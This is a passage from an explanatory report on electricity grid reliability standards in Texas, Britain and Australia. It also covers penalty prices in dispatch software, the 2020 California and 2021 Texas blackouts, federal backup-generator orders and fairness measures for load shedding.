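The grid is short of supply during these hours, but most customers keep their power. If utilities cut 5% of demand in each such hour, the average customer would lose power for about 8 minutes a year with 2.8 hours of shortage, and about 75 minutes with 25 hours.

The cost of capacity is also open to dispute. In ERCOT's (2026) compilation of public comments, 12 of the 13 commenters who answered the question supported updating its estimate for 2026. One commenter warned against making large changes to it based on short-term supply-chain problems. If the true cost is $150,000 instead of $100,000, the optimum for the Texas average rises from 2.8 hours to 4.2.

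The rule assumes that a new plant always works when it is needed. If the plant is available in only 90% of shortage hours, each megawatt prevents fewer outages and the optimal H rises by about a ninth. The rule also uses the same hourly value for the hundredth hour of an outage as for the first, so it is least reliable for disasters.

### One day in ten years

North American planners have traditionally used a simpler target, under which supply should fall short on no more than one day in ten years. The loss-of-load expectation (LOLE) is the number of days a year on which planners expect a shortage, so this target is an LOLE of 0.1 days a year.

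The origin of this convention is not well documented. American engineers began applying probability to reserve capacity in the first half of the twentieth century, and the figure seems to have spread as a rule of thumb based on their judgment. It does not appear to come from any calculation of what outages cost customers.

The one-day-in-ten-years target is also ambiguous. Some people read it as 24 hours of shortage in ten years, or 2.4 hours a year, close to the 2.8 hours that the Texas average gives. Most planners count any day with a shortage, however brief, which makes the target much stricter. If a typical shortage lasts four hours, one in ten years comes to only 0.4 hours a year. By the rule above, at $100,000 per megawatt, that target makes sense only if VOLL is $250,000 per MWh.

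The target may still be reasonable, because VOLL surveys leave out most of the harm from deadly outages and the public may want more protection than the surveys indicate. A regulator who sets the target for these reasons should say so, because customers are paying for the extra reliability.

### The three-part standard in Texas

An LOLE doesn't measure how large shortages are. Suppose that once every ten years, one grid has a two-hour shortage of 1,000 megawatts and another has a 70-hour shortage of 15,000 megawatts. If planners count events, both grids have an LOLE of 0.1, even though customers of the second lose more than 500 times as much energy. In a fact sheet about the standard that Texas adopted in September 2024, ERCOT (2026) gives this weakness as the reason the state now has three criteria.

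The text of the rule, the Public Utility Commission of Texas' *Reliability Standard for the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) Region*, requires ERCOT to run a large number of computer simulations and check the results against these limits:

| Criterion | Limit | Exceptions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | On average, no more than one shortage in ten years | None, since it is an average |
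| Duration | Less than 12 hours | 1% of simulations |
| Magnitude | Less than the load that utilities can safely rotate | 1% of simulations |

The magnitude limit is the most unusual of the three. It addresses a problem from February 2021, when the power cut grew too large for many utilities to rotate among their customers. ERCOT proposed a limit of 13,988 megawatts for 2026, based on information from the utilities, and 14,509 megawatts for 2029. The 2021 cut reached 20,000 megawatts and lasted nearly three days, which would have far exceeded both the magnitude and duration limits.

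The magnitude limit also makes planning depend on the shedding lists. Each feeder a utility exempts lowers the limit, so the state may need more capacity to meet it. An exemption for a shopping district could in principle raise everyone's bill. But if utilities can switch off new data centres in an emergency, the amount they can safely cut may increase. Some commenters told ERCOT that it might have to revise its assumptions once the state's rules for large loads are final.

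The 1% exceptions also mean that, if each simulation represents one year, Texas could have a disaster on the scale of 2021 almost once a century on average and still pass the test on duration and magnitude. Some tolerance is sensible because eliminating the risk would be extremely expensive, but a customer who hears that outages must last less than 12 hours might not realize that the standard allows exceptions.

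The frequency criterion is strict compared with the state's own VOLL. Even if every shortage lasted the full 12 hours, one shortage in ten years would average 1.2 hours a year. At $100,000 per megawatt, this implies a VOLL of about $83,000, more than twice the official $35,000. If the grid failed the standard, ERCOT would have to propose changes to the market and estimate their costs, and the commission would then decide whether to make any, so new plants would not follow automatically.

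Whether the grid passes will depend heavily on the model's assumptions. ERCOT had assumed that the state's cold-weather rules for plants would prevent 85% of weather-related failures. For 2026, it proposed assuming that the rules would be less effective in extreme temperatures. Seven of the 12 commenters on this question disagreed, and several cited how well plants had performed in a more recent winter storm. ERCOT also wanted to give recent weather years more weight than older ones, which 9 of 11 commenters opposed. These are technical questions with right answers that nobody knows yet. Customers on the shedding list bear the risk if planners are too optimistic, while everyone pays for unneeded capacity if they are too pessimistic.

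The first assessment was due in 2026, but ERCOT (2026) said in its monthly report for June that a revision to its demand forecast would delay it. Walton (2026) reported in *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor's data center audit by December* that officials then warned that the pause on connecting new data centres could affect both the forecast and the assessment. A standard for the next three years is hard to apply when nobody knows how many data centres will be running by then.

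### Britain and Australia

Britain's reliability standard, set by regulations in 2014, is an LOLE of three hours a year, and the government uses it to decide how much capacity to buy at auction. According to *Capacity Market reset*, an analysis by the law firm CMS, the government has kept this standard for its next auctions and puts the net cost of new capacity at £49 per kilowatt a year. That is £49,000 per megawatt, so by the rule above, three hours implies a VOLL of about £16,300 per MWh.

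The reliability standard in the regulations may no longer describe how much reliability Britain buys. The Panel of Technical Experts (2026), which advises the government, pointed out in its report on the system operator's 2026 recommendations that the operator had made an ad hoc adjustment to keep reliability at the level it had recommended the year before. The panel suggested that officials had in practice set auction targets according to their own appetite for risk, and it urged the government to review the standard. DESNZ's *Security of Electricity Supply* (2026), a letter from the energy department to the operator, confirms that the government considered the panel's advice when it set the auction parameters in July.

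Hours may also not be the right thing to count. LCP Delta and Frontier Economics' *Exploring reliability standard metrics in net zero transition* warned that a three-hour LOLE may not reflect the risks of a grid that relies mainly on wind and sun. A long spell without wind could cause a much deeper shortage than the failure of one plant, yet each hour of either would count the same.

Australia avoids this problem by counting energy. In the national market, which covers the eastern and southern states, customers in each region should lose no more than 0.002% of the electricity they want each year to insufficient supply, an average of about 10 minutes per customer. AEMC is the commission that makes the market's rules. In April 2026, its Reliability Panel's *2026 Reliability Standard and Settings Review* (2026) recommended relaxing the limit to 0.003%, or about 16 minutes, from July 2028 to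 June 2032.

The panel gave two main reasons, both of which raise H in H = C / V. New gas plants had become more expensive, and a 2024 survey by the energy regulator had found that customers valued reliability less than before. In the panel's model, total costs barely changed between 0.002% and 0.0035%, though the choice within that range still affects who bears them.

Several electricity companies and the market operator asked the panel to keep the existing limit. One company, CS Energy, argued that the pandemic had distorted the survey period. Consumer representatives wanted to relax the limit further, and noted that the model put the lowest total cost at between 0.004% and 0.0045%. The Justice and Equity Centre, an advocacy group, argued in its *Submission to AEMC 2026 Reliability Standard and Settings Review* (2025) that avoiding outages had cost consumers far more in recent years than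 the outages themselves. Energy Consumers Australia complained in its *Submission to the Australian Energy Market Commission (AEMC) and the Reliability Panel* (2026) that market settings, which include the cap on wholesale prices, were much higher than reliability required.

Consumer groups ask for a standard that allows more blackouts because their members pay for reliability in every bill and have rarely lost power to supply shortages. Generators benefit financially from a strict standard, which tends to justify higher prices for their output, but they may still be right about the risks.

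The change is not yet certain because AEMC would have to amend the rules, as the AEMC Reliability Panel requested in its *Rule Change Request to amend the reliability standard* (2026). The 0.002% limit applies until the end of June 2028 in any case.

### Who pays, and who benefits?

If outages averaged 16 minutes a year, almost nobody would lose 16 minutes every year. The Australian panel explained that this average is equivalent to five hours of rotating outages for about half the population once every ten years, compared with about three hours under the present limit. The other half would lose no power. The panel acknowledged that the effects of load shedding are uneven, but its standard doesn't limit how uneven they can be, so a region could meet it even if the same suburbs took every cut.

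Statewide averages can also hide local shortages. Power may be plentiful in one part of Texas and short in another if the lines between them are full. ERCOT offered to model each zone separately, for information only, and commenters split evenly on whether it should. One commenter warned that the results could be used on their own to justify requiring new transmission lines or deciding who pays for them.

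Customers share the cost of extra capacity much more widely than the protection it gives. Suppose a region adds 1,000 MW of reserve for $100 million a year and recovers the money in proportion to electricity use. With the Texas shares, homes pay $30 million and businesses $70 million. If the reserve prevents 2,800 MWh of outages a year, the benefit at the average value of lost load (VOLL) is also about $100 million, so the investment roughly breaks even.

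But if utilities would have made all of those cuts to homes, the benefit is only $11 million at the value households themselves place on avoiding them. Households pay $30 million for that benefit, while factories pay for protection from cuts they would never have suffered. Factories do benefit in other ways, because extra capacity lowers prices when supply is tight and makes a collapse of the whole grid less likely.

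A planner who noticed this might use the household value, because households are the ones who lose power. The Australian panel tested a version of this as a sensitivity analysis but based its recommendation on an average of all customers. In Texas, the household value would raise the optimal shortage from 2.8 hours a year to 25. Cutting homes first would make outages appear to cost less, which would weaken the case for new plants, and homes would then lose power more often. The reasoning is valid, but it relies on a survey that barely accounts for the danger of a freezing house.

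Most outages have nothing to do with these standards. In Australia's national market, insufficient supply accounted for only 0.1% of the energy that customers lost to outages between 2011 and 2024, while faults in local distribution networks accounted for over 96%. For someone at the end of a long rural line, a second line or a faster repair crew would probably prevent far more hours without power than another gas plant. Extra plants mainly protect customers against rare regional shortages, and who benefits during those shortages still depends on the utility's shedding list.

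## What does dispatch software count as a cost in an emergency?

Economic dispatch chooses the cheapest combination of plants that will meet demand. On an ordinary day, the costs are mostly fuel. In an emergency, penalty prices matter too, and some kinds of harm have no price.

### One line and one town

Suppose a town needs 100 megawatts. A small plant in the town can produce 10 megawatts at $200 per megawatt-hour (MWh). A large plant some distance away can produce 200 megawatts at $30, but the only line to the town can safely carry 80.

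Let A be the output of the large plant and B the output of the small one. Let S be the amount by which the line is overloaded, and U the demand that goes unserved. The software chooses the values that minimise the cost per hour:

30 × A + 200 × B + (line penalty × S) + (shortage penalty × U)

The values must satisfy these conditions, and none of them can be negative:

- A + B + U = 100, so all demand is either met or cut
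- A ≤ 200 and B ≤ 10, the limits of the plants
- A ≤ 80 + S, the limit of the line plus any overload

If S and U both had to be zero, the problem would have no solution, because only 90 megawatts can reach the town. Software that returned no answer in a shortage would be useless, so the penalty prices, which nobody has to pay, let it break a limit instead.

In this example the small plant runs at full output either way. The last 10 megawatts must either overload the line or go unserved.

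| Line penalty per MWh | Shortage penalty per MWh | Cost if the line is overloaded | Cost if the town is cut | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $2,000 | $14,700 | $24,400 | Overload the line |
| $3,000 | $2,000 | $34,700 | $24,400 | Cut the town by 10 MW |

The dispatch software meets all of the town's demand when the line penalty is below $1,970, but leaves a tenth of it unserved if the penalty is even a dollar above that.

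An engineer may have a good reason for the higher penalty. An overloaded line heats up and sags, and if it fails, the town loses nearly all its power. But if this line could carry an extra eighth for half an hour without damage, the higher penalty would make the software cut people off for very little gain in safety.

Penalty prices can also favour one place over another. Suppose that cutting 1 megawatt of demand in one town takes 0.8 megawatts off an overloaded line, while cutting 1 megawatt in a second town takes off only 0.4. Removing a 10-megawatt overload then requires a cut of 12.5 megawatts in the first town or 25 in the second. If the penalty per megawatt is the same in both towns, the software will cut power to the first town every time. This keeps each cut as small as possible, but people in the first town bear all of them.

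When dispatch software shows that supply will fall short, the system operator uses reserves or orders utilities to shed load. The software does not usually switch customers off itself, but its ranking of penalties affects how large the shortfall is.

### California's exports in August 2020

The California Independent System Operator (CAISO) runs the grid that serves about 80% of the state's electricity demand. On the evening of 14 August 2020, during a heat wave across the western United States, it ordered utilities to cut about 1,000 megawatts of demand, and the next evening about 500 megawatts. The *Preliminary Root Cause Analysis* (CAISO, CPUC and CEC, 2020), the official inquiry by the operator and two state agencies, reports that about 492,000 customers lost power on the first evening and 321,000 on the second. Some were without power for eight minutes and others for two and a half hours.

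During those cuts, the market software gave close to 3,000 megawatts of exports to neighbouring grids priority over California's own demand. The figure comes from CAISO's independent market monitor, in *Report on system and market conditions, issues and performance* (2020).

The first was CAISO's day-ahead market, in which California's utilities and out-of-state buyers compete for the same supply. The utilities had scheduled 1,792 megawatts less than their customers turned out to need at the most difficult moment of 14 August, just before 7 p.m., and 3,219 megawatts less than they needed the following evening. California therefore appeared to have spare electricity, and the market sold it to buyers elsewhere.

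CAISO then ran a reliability check using its own demand forecast instead of the utilities' bids. The check should have shown that the grid could not support all of the exports. The software ran two passes. The first reduced low-priority exports before it let supply fall short of local demand. The second, designed to produce consistent prices, kept the exports and relaxed the requirement that supply equal demand. Because of a pricing change first introduced in 2014, CAISO took the final schedules from the second pass. This made sense in its other markets but was unnecessary for the reliability check.

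Finally, the schedules passed into the real-time market, where the penalty for cutting exports that had cleared the day before was $1,050 or $1,100 per MWh, higher than the penalty for failing to meet local demand. The cheapest solution was therefore to leave Californians short of power. Operators could have overridden this by hand, but they cut only about 90 megawatts of exports on the first day and 30 on the second.

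Cutting a third of the exports might not have prevented the blackouts, because California was also receiving emergency help from its neighbours. While customers were without power, a regional real-time market supplied an average of 1,346 megawatts on 14 August and 530 the next day. Much of this came from the areas of the same southwestern utilities that were receiving the exports, and those utilities might have stopped helping if CAISO had cut them off.

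CAISO, CPUC and CEC give other reasons for caution about cutting exports. Operators had no ready list of which exports had low priority. Neighbouring grids had received no warning, so a sudden cut could have put them into an emergency too. Some imports could flow only because exports were using the same lines in the opposite direction. The inquiry found that plants without contracts to serve California's reliability needs were producing more than the total exports during the emergencies, so out-of-state buyers could argue that they were not taking power Californians had paid to reserve.

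A household in Phoenix needs air conditioning as much as one in Fresno, and there is a reasonable case for honouring a sale made the day before. But no one had openly decided to rank these sales above local customers. The ranking resulted partly from a change meant to make prices consistent.

CAISO's correction to the reliability check took effect on 5 September. Exports that fail the check now have to bid again, and those that do rank below local demand. Over that hot holiday weekend, the new rules reduced exports by up to 1,500 megawatts, and CAISO did not have to shed any load. The market monitor thought the change had played a key role. It also noted that exports that passed the check still ranked above local customers, and it urged grid operators across the West to agree on a common rule.

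### The $9,000 price in Texas

In California the penalty prices affected who got power. In Texas, six months later, the dispute was about who should pay.

ERCOT's market price normally rises as reserves run low, which encourages generators to produce more and large users to consume less. During the blackouts of February 2021, it fell to as little as $1,200 per MWh. The pricing algorithm did not account for load shedding, according to a staff summary of the later Texas Supreme Court case *Public Utility Commission of Texas v. Luminant Energy Co.* After utilities cut off 20,000 megawatts of demand, the software compared supply only with the demand still connected, which made the shortage seem much less severe and in effect counted families in freezing homes as wanting no electricity.

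On 15 February the state's Public Utility Commission ordered ERCOT to correct this. The commission reasoned that when customers are being cut off, "scarcity is at its maximum" and the price should be too (quoted in Court of Civil Appeals of Texas, 2023). ERCOT adjusted the algorithm so that the price rose to the legal cap of $9,000, which was also the value of lost load in its pricing formula. The commission issued a second order on 16 February.

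There was a good argument for a high price. A typical gas plant burns about 8 million British thermal units (MMBtu) of gas to produce 1 MWh, so when gas cost more than $150 per MMBtu, as it did at some Texas trading points that week, such a plant lost money selling power at $1,200 per MWh. A high price also gave factories a reason to stay shut, but it could not restart the many power plants that had frozen.

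With a supply of 50,000 megawatts, the difference between $1,200 and $9,000 per megawatt-hour is $390 million an hour, although companies had agreed prices for much of this electricity in advance. Gas sellers gained, as did generators that kept running and had power left to sell. Companies that had promised more electricity than they could produce, or had not bought enough beforehand, lost money.

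Some generators also lost money. Vistra, the parent company of Luminant, lost at least $1.6 billion, according to the Texas Tribune (2023). The company had to pay very high prices for gas and buy electricity on the market to supply its customers.

Most households had fixed rates, so the $9,000 price did not immediately affect their bills. For the few whose rates followed the wholesale market, using 3 kilowatts cost $27 an hour. Several electricity companies went bankrupt. The state later allowed companies to spread some of their losses over many years through bonds. Customers repay these bonds through their bills, so some people who lost power are helping to pay for the electricity that others received.

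The strongest criticism was that ERCOT kept the price at $9,000 until 9 a.m. on Friday, although load shedding had ended just before midnight on Wednesday. Potomac Economics, the independent market monitor, argued that the commission's reasoning no longer applied once load shedding had ended. It calculated that the extra 33 hours had added $16 billion to the cost of electricity in the market and recommended correcting the prices. Much less than $16 billion would have changed hands, because many companies were both buyers and sellers or had fixed their prices in advance.

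ERCOT argued that the grid was still fragile and that a lower price might have brought large users back too quickly. The commission declined to change the prices, partly because companies had already made decisions based on them. The monitor's argument seems stronger insofar as the high price was meant to represent customers who had been cut off, since by Thursday there were none. ERCOT's concern about large users might have justified a high price for some of Thursday, but not necessarily a price at the cap for all 33 hours.

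Luminant challenged the two orders in court. In March 2023 an appeals court ruled against the commission, finding that it had "eliminat[ed] competition entirely" by fixing the price at the cap, as quoted by the law firm McGuireWoods. The Texas Supreme Court reversed that ruling 7–0 on 14 June 2024, according to E&E News' *Court finds Texas was right to max out electricity prices*. The court held that the commission had acted within its powers and had substantially complied with the procedure for emergency rules, according to Locke Lord's *Texas Supreme Court Issues Electric Opinion on PUC Orders* (2024).

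According to the law firm Reed Smith, the court found that the state's goal of market pricing must sometimes give way to its goal of a reliable grid, and that judges should let the commission decide when. The regulators could still have recalculated the prices, but they did not have to. The ruling therefore settles who may override the price formula, but not whether $9,000 was the right figure. The cap has since fallen to $5,000, according to The Dallas Express.

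### Federal orders to use backup generators

Under section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, the US energy secretary can order power plants to run in an emergency, even if this breaks environmental rules. Since Congress amended the section in 2015, a company that breaks such a rule by obeying an order is not liable for it. The Department of Energy must limit an order that conflicts with environmental rules to the hours when it is necessary, and must minimise the environmental harm. Such an order expires after 90 days at most, but the department can renew it.

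In January 2026 the department began to use this authority for generators that do not normally supply the grid. Its orders allowed system operators to have data centres and other large users switch to their own backup generators, many of which burn diesel. This frees the grid power they would have used. Wittenberg (2026), in *Wright uses deep freeze to unleash data center generators*, described the approach as novel and reported that it put reliability ahead of air pollution rules.

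The department issued several more of these orders during the summer. Department of Energy's *PJM Interconnection, L.L.C. Order No. 202-26-33A Regarding Backup Generation Resources* (2026), issued on 3 July during a heat wave, extended an earlier order for PJM's region. PJM had nearly needed to use the backup generators on the evening of 2 July. The order made the generators a last resort and exempted those serving critical sites, as did the Southwest Power Pool order later that month.

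The order's main conditions were these:

| Subject | What the order required |
|---|---|
| Hours of use | Only the times and limits that PJM sets under the order |
| Environmental rules | Monitoring, reporting and record-keeping "to the maximum extent feasible" |
| Reporting | A list of the generators used, sent to the department within a day |
| Further information | Details of environmental effects, if the department asks |
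| Cost | Companies may recover it through electricity rates |
| End date | 7 July, after which all the usual rules apply |

The order did not name any pollutant or set a temporary limit in place of the usual ones. It also did not require anyone to warn the neighbours or measure the air around the generators. It covered batteries as well as diesel engines, but did not require PJM to use the batteries first.

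### Who breathes the exhaust?

People who live or work near the data centres are the most exposed to the extra pollution, and many of PJM's data centres are in northern Virginia. Environmentalists there worried in January that residents and regulators might not be fully aware of it, according to e-mc2.gr's *Data Centers in PJM Grid Can Rely Solely on Generators*.

Diesel exhaust contains fine particles and nitrogen oxides, which can worsen asthma and heart disease. Many large backup generators meet a federal standard that allows about 6 kilograms of nitrogen oxides per MWh. A 100-megawatt data centre running on such generators for five hours could emit about 3 tonnes. A modern gas plant with good pollution controls would emit less than 50 kilograms for the same amount of electricity.

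Five hours of this would do much less harm than a long blackout in a heat wave, but the hours could add up. The 14 July order, described in the Department of Energy's *Federal Power Act Section 202(c)* (2026), allowed PJM to use backup generators for another week and directed it to run specified power plants. In October the department issued a similar order for the 13th to the 16th. The department's *Energy Secretary Secures Mid-Atlantic Grid Ahead of Anticipated Stressed System Conditions* (2026) attributed the risk to high demand and the large number of plants and lines out of service for planned work.

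Plants need maintenance, and autumn is usually a sensible time for it. But companies schedule it in advance, so this shortage was more foreseeable than a sudden plant failure. If emergency orders become a routine way to get through the maintenance season, the region will rely on backup generators for part of its reserve without the agreement of the people who live near them. The department estimates that the country has more than 35,000 megawatts of unused backup generation, so it could use this power much more widely.

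Orders under Section 202(c) have granted long exemptions before. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act* (2026) lists nitrogen oxides, mercury, carbon monoxide and wastewater among the kinds of pollution that past orders allowed to exceed normal limits. In the longest case it found, orders from June 2017 to March 2019 let two coal-fired units in Virginia exceed their mercury limits when the grid needed them, while a transmission project was being built. In July 2025, an order allowed a 397-megawatt oil-fired unit near Baltimore to exceed its environmental limit on operating hours, according to Power Magazine (2025).

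### Costs left out of the calculation

Pollution usually affects dispatch through limits, such as a cap on how many hours a plant may run, or through charges that companies include in their bids. The software assigns no cost to harm from pollution that stays within the limits and carries no charge. When an emergency order lifts a limit without adding a charge, the software assigns no cost to the extra harm either.

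Suppose PJM needs one of two diesel sites, and that someone has estimated the damage each would do to people's health.

| Site | Fuel cost per MWh | Health damage per MWh | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beside a housing estate | $250 | $300 | $550 |
| In open country | $280 | $60 | $340 |

Software that counts only fuel picks the site beside the housing estate, but counting health damage as well switches its choice to the other site. Both totals are far below the cost of an outage at any of the usual values of lost load, so including pollution would mostly change which generators run first. It would rarely mean cutting off homes to keep a generator idle.

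For the most part, regulators should set these costs, because dispatch engineers have no authority to weigh asthma in one county against blackouts in another. An engineer who quietly added a health cost would be making a hidden value tradeoff, even if the figure was good. Estimates of health costs are also uncertain, and companies that lost business because of them would be entitled to challenge them.

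But the reply works only if some regulator does it. The energy secretary issues the emergency orders, environmental agencies set the usual limits, and FERC oversees the rates that recover the cost. Each could reasonably assume that ranking the diesel generators was someone else's job. The July order left PJM to choose among them, and PJM would have had to choose even without any information about the people living nearby.

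Regulators who put a price on pollution also have to decide whether it applies in an emergency. California's charge on greenhouse gases covers electricity from other states, and generators in those states can choose whether to offer power subject to the charge. CAISO's market monitor found that, at times during the August 2020 blackouts, the regional market had no more of this power to send. The effect was probably small, since the 15-minute and 5-minute markets never ran out at the same time. Still, the state could have decided beforehand whether to suspend the rule when customers were about to lose power. Similarly, the Department of Energy could require PJM to prepare a list before the summer that puts batteries first and the diesel generators closest to homes last.

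## Can fairness be written into the software?

Software can already minimise the cost of a power cut, so in principle it could also limit how unfairly the cut is distributed. An engineer would first need to define fairness precisely enough for the software to calculate it. Several such definitions exist, and a cut that is fair under one is often unfair under another.

### Three districts and 70 megawatts

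Suppose a utility supplies an industrial district that needs 50 megawatts, a mixed district that needs 30 and a residential district that needs 20. Only 70 megawatts are available for the next hour, so the utility has to cut 30.

The software could cut every district's power by the same percentage, or by the same number of megawatts. It could also minimise the total cost of the lost electricity. For example, an official table might value a lost megawatt-hour at $20,000 in the industrial district, $10,000 in the mixed one and $4,000 in the residential one.

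The utility could instead protect the places where an outage does the most harm. It might give the industrial district a weight of 1, the mixed district 1.5, and the residential district, where many people are old or ill, 4. It would then multiply each district's percentage cut by its weight and choose the cuts that make the largest result as small as possible.

| Rule | MW cut (industrial, mixed, residential) | Share of demand served | Cost of the cuts |
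|---|---|---|---|
| Equal percentages | 15, 9, 6 | 70%, 70%, 70% | $414,000 |
| Equal megawatts | 10, 10, 10 | 80%, 67%, 50% | $340,000 |
| Least cost | 0, 10, 20 | 100%, 67%, 0% | $180,000 |
| Weighted by vulnerability | 20, 8, 2 | 60%, 73%, 90% | $488,000 |

Each rule can be defended. Cutting equal percentages treats every unit of demand alike. Cutting equal megawatts takes the same amount of power from each district, though this is half of the residential district's power and only a fifth of the industrial district's. The least-cost rule keeps the total loss down by blacking out the whole residential district. The weighted rule protects the people most at risk, but the factories and their workers bear the losses.

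None of the four rules is based on how many people lose power. If most of the population lives in the residential district, a rule that minimised that number would produce yet another result.

### The main measures

The Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income, runs from 0, when everyone has the same, towards 1, when one recipient has everything. Let u be the share of demand that a district receives, n the number of districts and ū the average share. Then:

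G = (sum of |uᵢ − uⱼ| over all i and j) / (2 × n² × ū)

Equal percentages score 0 and the least-cost rule scores 0.40. Equal megawatts score 0.10 and the weighted rule 0.09, although the residential district does worst under one and best under the other. These two scores are close because the formula measures only how far apart the districts are, not which ones do better.

The ranking also depends on whether the engineer enters the share of demand served or the share cut. With the shares cut, the equal-megawatts rule scores 0.19 and the weighted rule 0.26, the reverse of their order with the shares served. The order changes because the formula divides the gaps between districts, which are the same either way, by a different average.

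Max-min fairness means making the share of demand met in the worst-served district as large as possible, regardless of the other districts' shares. If 70 megawatts are available to meet 100 megawatts of demand, the worst-served district can get at most 70% of what it needs, so every district gets 70%.

Alpha-fairness covers a range of positions with a single formula. The software maximises:

- the sum of u^(1−α) / (1−α), if α is not 1
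- the sum of log u, if α is 1

The larger α is, the more the formula rewards an improvement for a district that has little. In the three-district example it gives these results:

| α | Industrial | Mixed | Residential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 50% | 83% | 100% |
| 2 | 58% | 75% | 92% |
| 10 | 68% | 71% | 74% |
| No upper limit (max-min) | 70% | 70% | 70% |

The row for α = 2 is close to the result with vulnerability weights, although the formula doesn't account for vulnerability. It favours the residential district because that district is small, and raising its share by one percentage point takes only 0.2 megawatts. A small district of holiday villas would get the same treatment.

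The formula is also easy to get wrong. *Fairness for distribution network operations and planning* (de Carvalho, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a review of such measures, prints the exponent as α − 1 instead of 1 − α. If a programmer copied that version and set α to 2, the software would serve as little power as possible.

### Equal service and greater need

Horizontal fairness means giving all affected places a comparable level of service, while vertical fairness means giving more weight to places where an outage does more harm. *Restoring Power Fairly* (Mao, Mehrani and colleagues, 2026) combines the two. The software first uses alpha-fairness to find a horizontally fair plan. It then minimises the largest weighted shortfall while keeping every place at or above a fraction β of the service it would get under the first plan.

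If the utility in the example starts from equal percentages and sets β at 0.9, every district must get at least 63% of its demand. The industrial district would otherwise get only 60%, so its cut shrinks from 20 megawatts to 18.5. The cuts in the mixed and residential districts rise to 9.2 and 2.3 megawatts. The weights have no effect if β is 1, and there is no guaranteed minimum if it is 0.

Mao and colleagues used a standard test network with made-up vulnerability scores. In some of their simulations, a single plan was the best possible for both equal service and prioritizing greater need, so the two goals do not always conflict.

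### What does fairness cost?

The price of fairness is the share of total benefit that a fairer allocation gives up:

Price of fairness = (U − F) / U

Here U is the total benefit of the most efficient allocation and F is the total benefit of the fairer one. If benefit means megawatt-hours served, the price of fairness in the three-district example is zero, because every rule serves 70 megawatt-hours. If it means dollars, the least-cost rule preserves $1.2 million of value and the equal-percentage rule preserves $966,000, so the price is about 20%. The price of the vulnerability weights is 26%.

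These percentages depend on the official table. Suppose that a lost megawatt-hour in the residential district really costs $25,000 because people fall ill in cold homes. The cuts under the weighted rule then cost $530,000, the lowest of the four, and those under the supposedly least-cost rule cost $600,000, the highest. Surveys of what households would pay to avoid an outage capture little of this harm, so a high price of fairness may only mean that the measure of efficiency omits some of the harm.

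More equality can also cost less. In the example, the price in dollars falls from 31% at α = 1 to 20% under max-min fairness. At low values of α, the software fully supplies the small districts first, because that is the easiest way to raise percentages, and it takes the power from the factories, where it is worth most according to the table. Mao and colleagues found a similar pattern in their simulations, which arose partly because some places needed much more power than others.

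De Carvalho and colleagues complain that few studies clearly state the downsides of fairness. They report that network companies usually face higher operating costs, but that well-placed customers can also lose some of their advantage.

### Trying it out

Researchers have tested such rules on computers, with varying amounts of real data.

*Algorithms for Fair Load Shedding in Developing Countries* (Oluwasuji, Malik and colleagues, 2018) compared four ways to choose individual homes to disconnect. The researchers had no household data from Nigeria, the country they had in mind, so they used summer readings from 372 homes in Austin, Texas, and kept only the appliances common in both places. They assumed that the utility could switch each home remotely.

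Their baseline method sorted homes at random into groups, each large enough to cover the shortage, and disconnected the group with the fewest past disconnections. The other methods used a queue, in which no home lost power again until all the others had. One disconnected the heaviest users first, another chose at random, and a third chose the households that would suffer the least discomfort. The researchers estimated discomfort by comparing a home's normal electricity use at that hour with its use in its busiest hour of the week.

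| Method | Total disconnections | Most for any home | Gap between most and least | Discomfort per disconnection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random groups | 78,159 | 317 | 180 | 0.63 |
| Queue, heaviest users first | 74,857 | 202 | 1 | 0.65 |
| Queue, random | 86,307 | 233 | 1 | 0.62 |
| Queue, least discomfort first | 95,538 | 257 | 1 | 0.55 |

The queue almost eliminated the gap between homes. Total discomfort was about 8% higher when the utility first disconnected the homes that would suffer least than when it first disconnected the heaviest users. Homes that suffer little from a cut are mostly using little power at the time, so the utility has to disconnect more of them. Oluwasuji, Malik and colleagues (2019) later replaced these rules of thumb with exact optimisation.

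*Considering fairness in the load shedding scheduling problem* (Rakotonirainy, Durbach and Nyirenda, 2019) looks at whole areas instead of homes. The researchers divided Cape Town into its 16 load-shedding areas and a week into 84 two-hour slots, then used software to find the cheapest schedule that met their fairness limits. One limit set the minimum number of cuts for every area. Others restricted how often an area could lose power on the same day or at the same time of day. The populations and land use were real, but the researchers had to invent the electricity demand and the costs of outages.

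With loose limits, the cheapest schedule cut power to a quarter of the areas more than 14 times in the week and to the rest once. It tended to spare areas with a lot of industry and commerce. When the researchers required at least five cuts in every area, three-quarters of the areas had exactly five, and the cost rose.

The invented costs also contain a value judgment. The researchers could not measure what an outage costs a household, so they chose figures that made the total cost to households roughly equal to the total cost to businesses. This assumption is reasonable for a demonstration, but in a real schedule it would largely determine how often residential areas lost power.

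Fang, Wang and Ding (2024), in *Equity-aware Load Shedding Optimization*, added a limit on the Gini coefficient to the software. They simulated a standard test network with 14 connection points, doubled its demand and switched off its largest generator, which left 440 megawatts of capacity for 518 megawatts of demand. Without an effective limit, the software made nearly all of the power cuts at three points, one of which lost almost all its power. With a strict limit, it spread the cuts over most of the network. This raised the total cost by 1.3% and the total cut by about 1 megawatt, from roughly 81 megawatts.

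That is a very small sacrifice, though the result comes from one small network and one emergency. A limit on the Gini coefficient also has a loophole. Cutting every district's power by a further ten percentage points leaves the gaps between districts unchanged but raises the average cut, so the coefficient falls. If the penalty for cutting power were low enough, the software could therefore meet a fairness limit by making everyone worse off. Fang and colleagues avoided this by setting the penalty at $500,000 for every megawatt-hour cut.

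### The fairest answer may be hard to compute

Max-min fairness makes only the smallest share as large as possible. Leximin does that first, then does the same for the second smallest share, and so on. *Fairly Wired* (Hartman, Baghel and Segal-Halevi, 2025) applies leximin to the time each home is connected. The paper is purely mathematical and uses no data.

In their model, a home gets no benefit unless all of its demand is met, just as a washing machine will not run on half power. They proved that even the max-min version is NP-hard, so nobody knows a method that is quick in every case. The difficulty appears when supply is half of demand. Every home can then have power half the time only if the utility can split the homes into two groups with exactly equal demand. This works for homes that need 3, 3, 2, 2 and 2 kilowatts, which split into 6 and 6, but not for homes that need 5, 3, 2 and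 2. With thousands of homes, checking every split would take far too long.

But a utility doesn't need a perfect answer. Most local networks branch like a tree in normal operation. For networks of this kind, Hartman and colleagues gave a method that runs in a reasonable time and comes as close to the best answer as the user wants.

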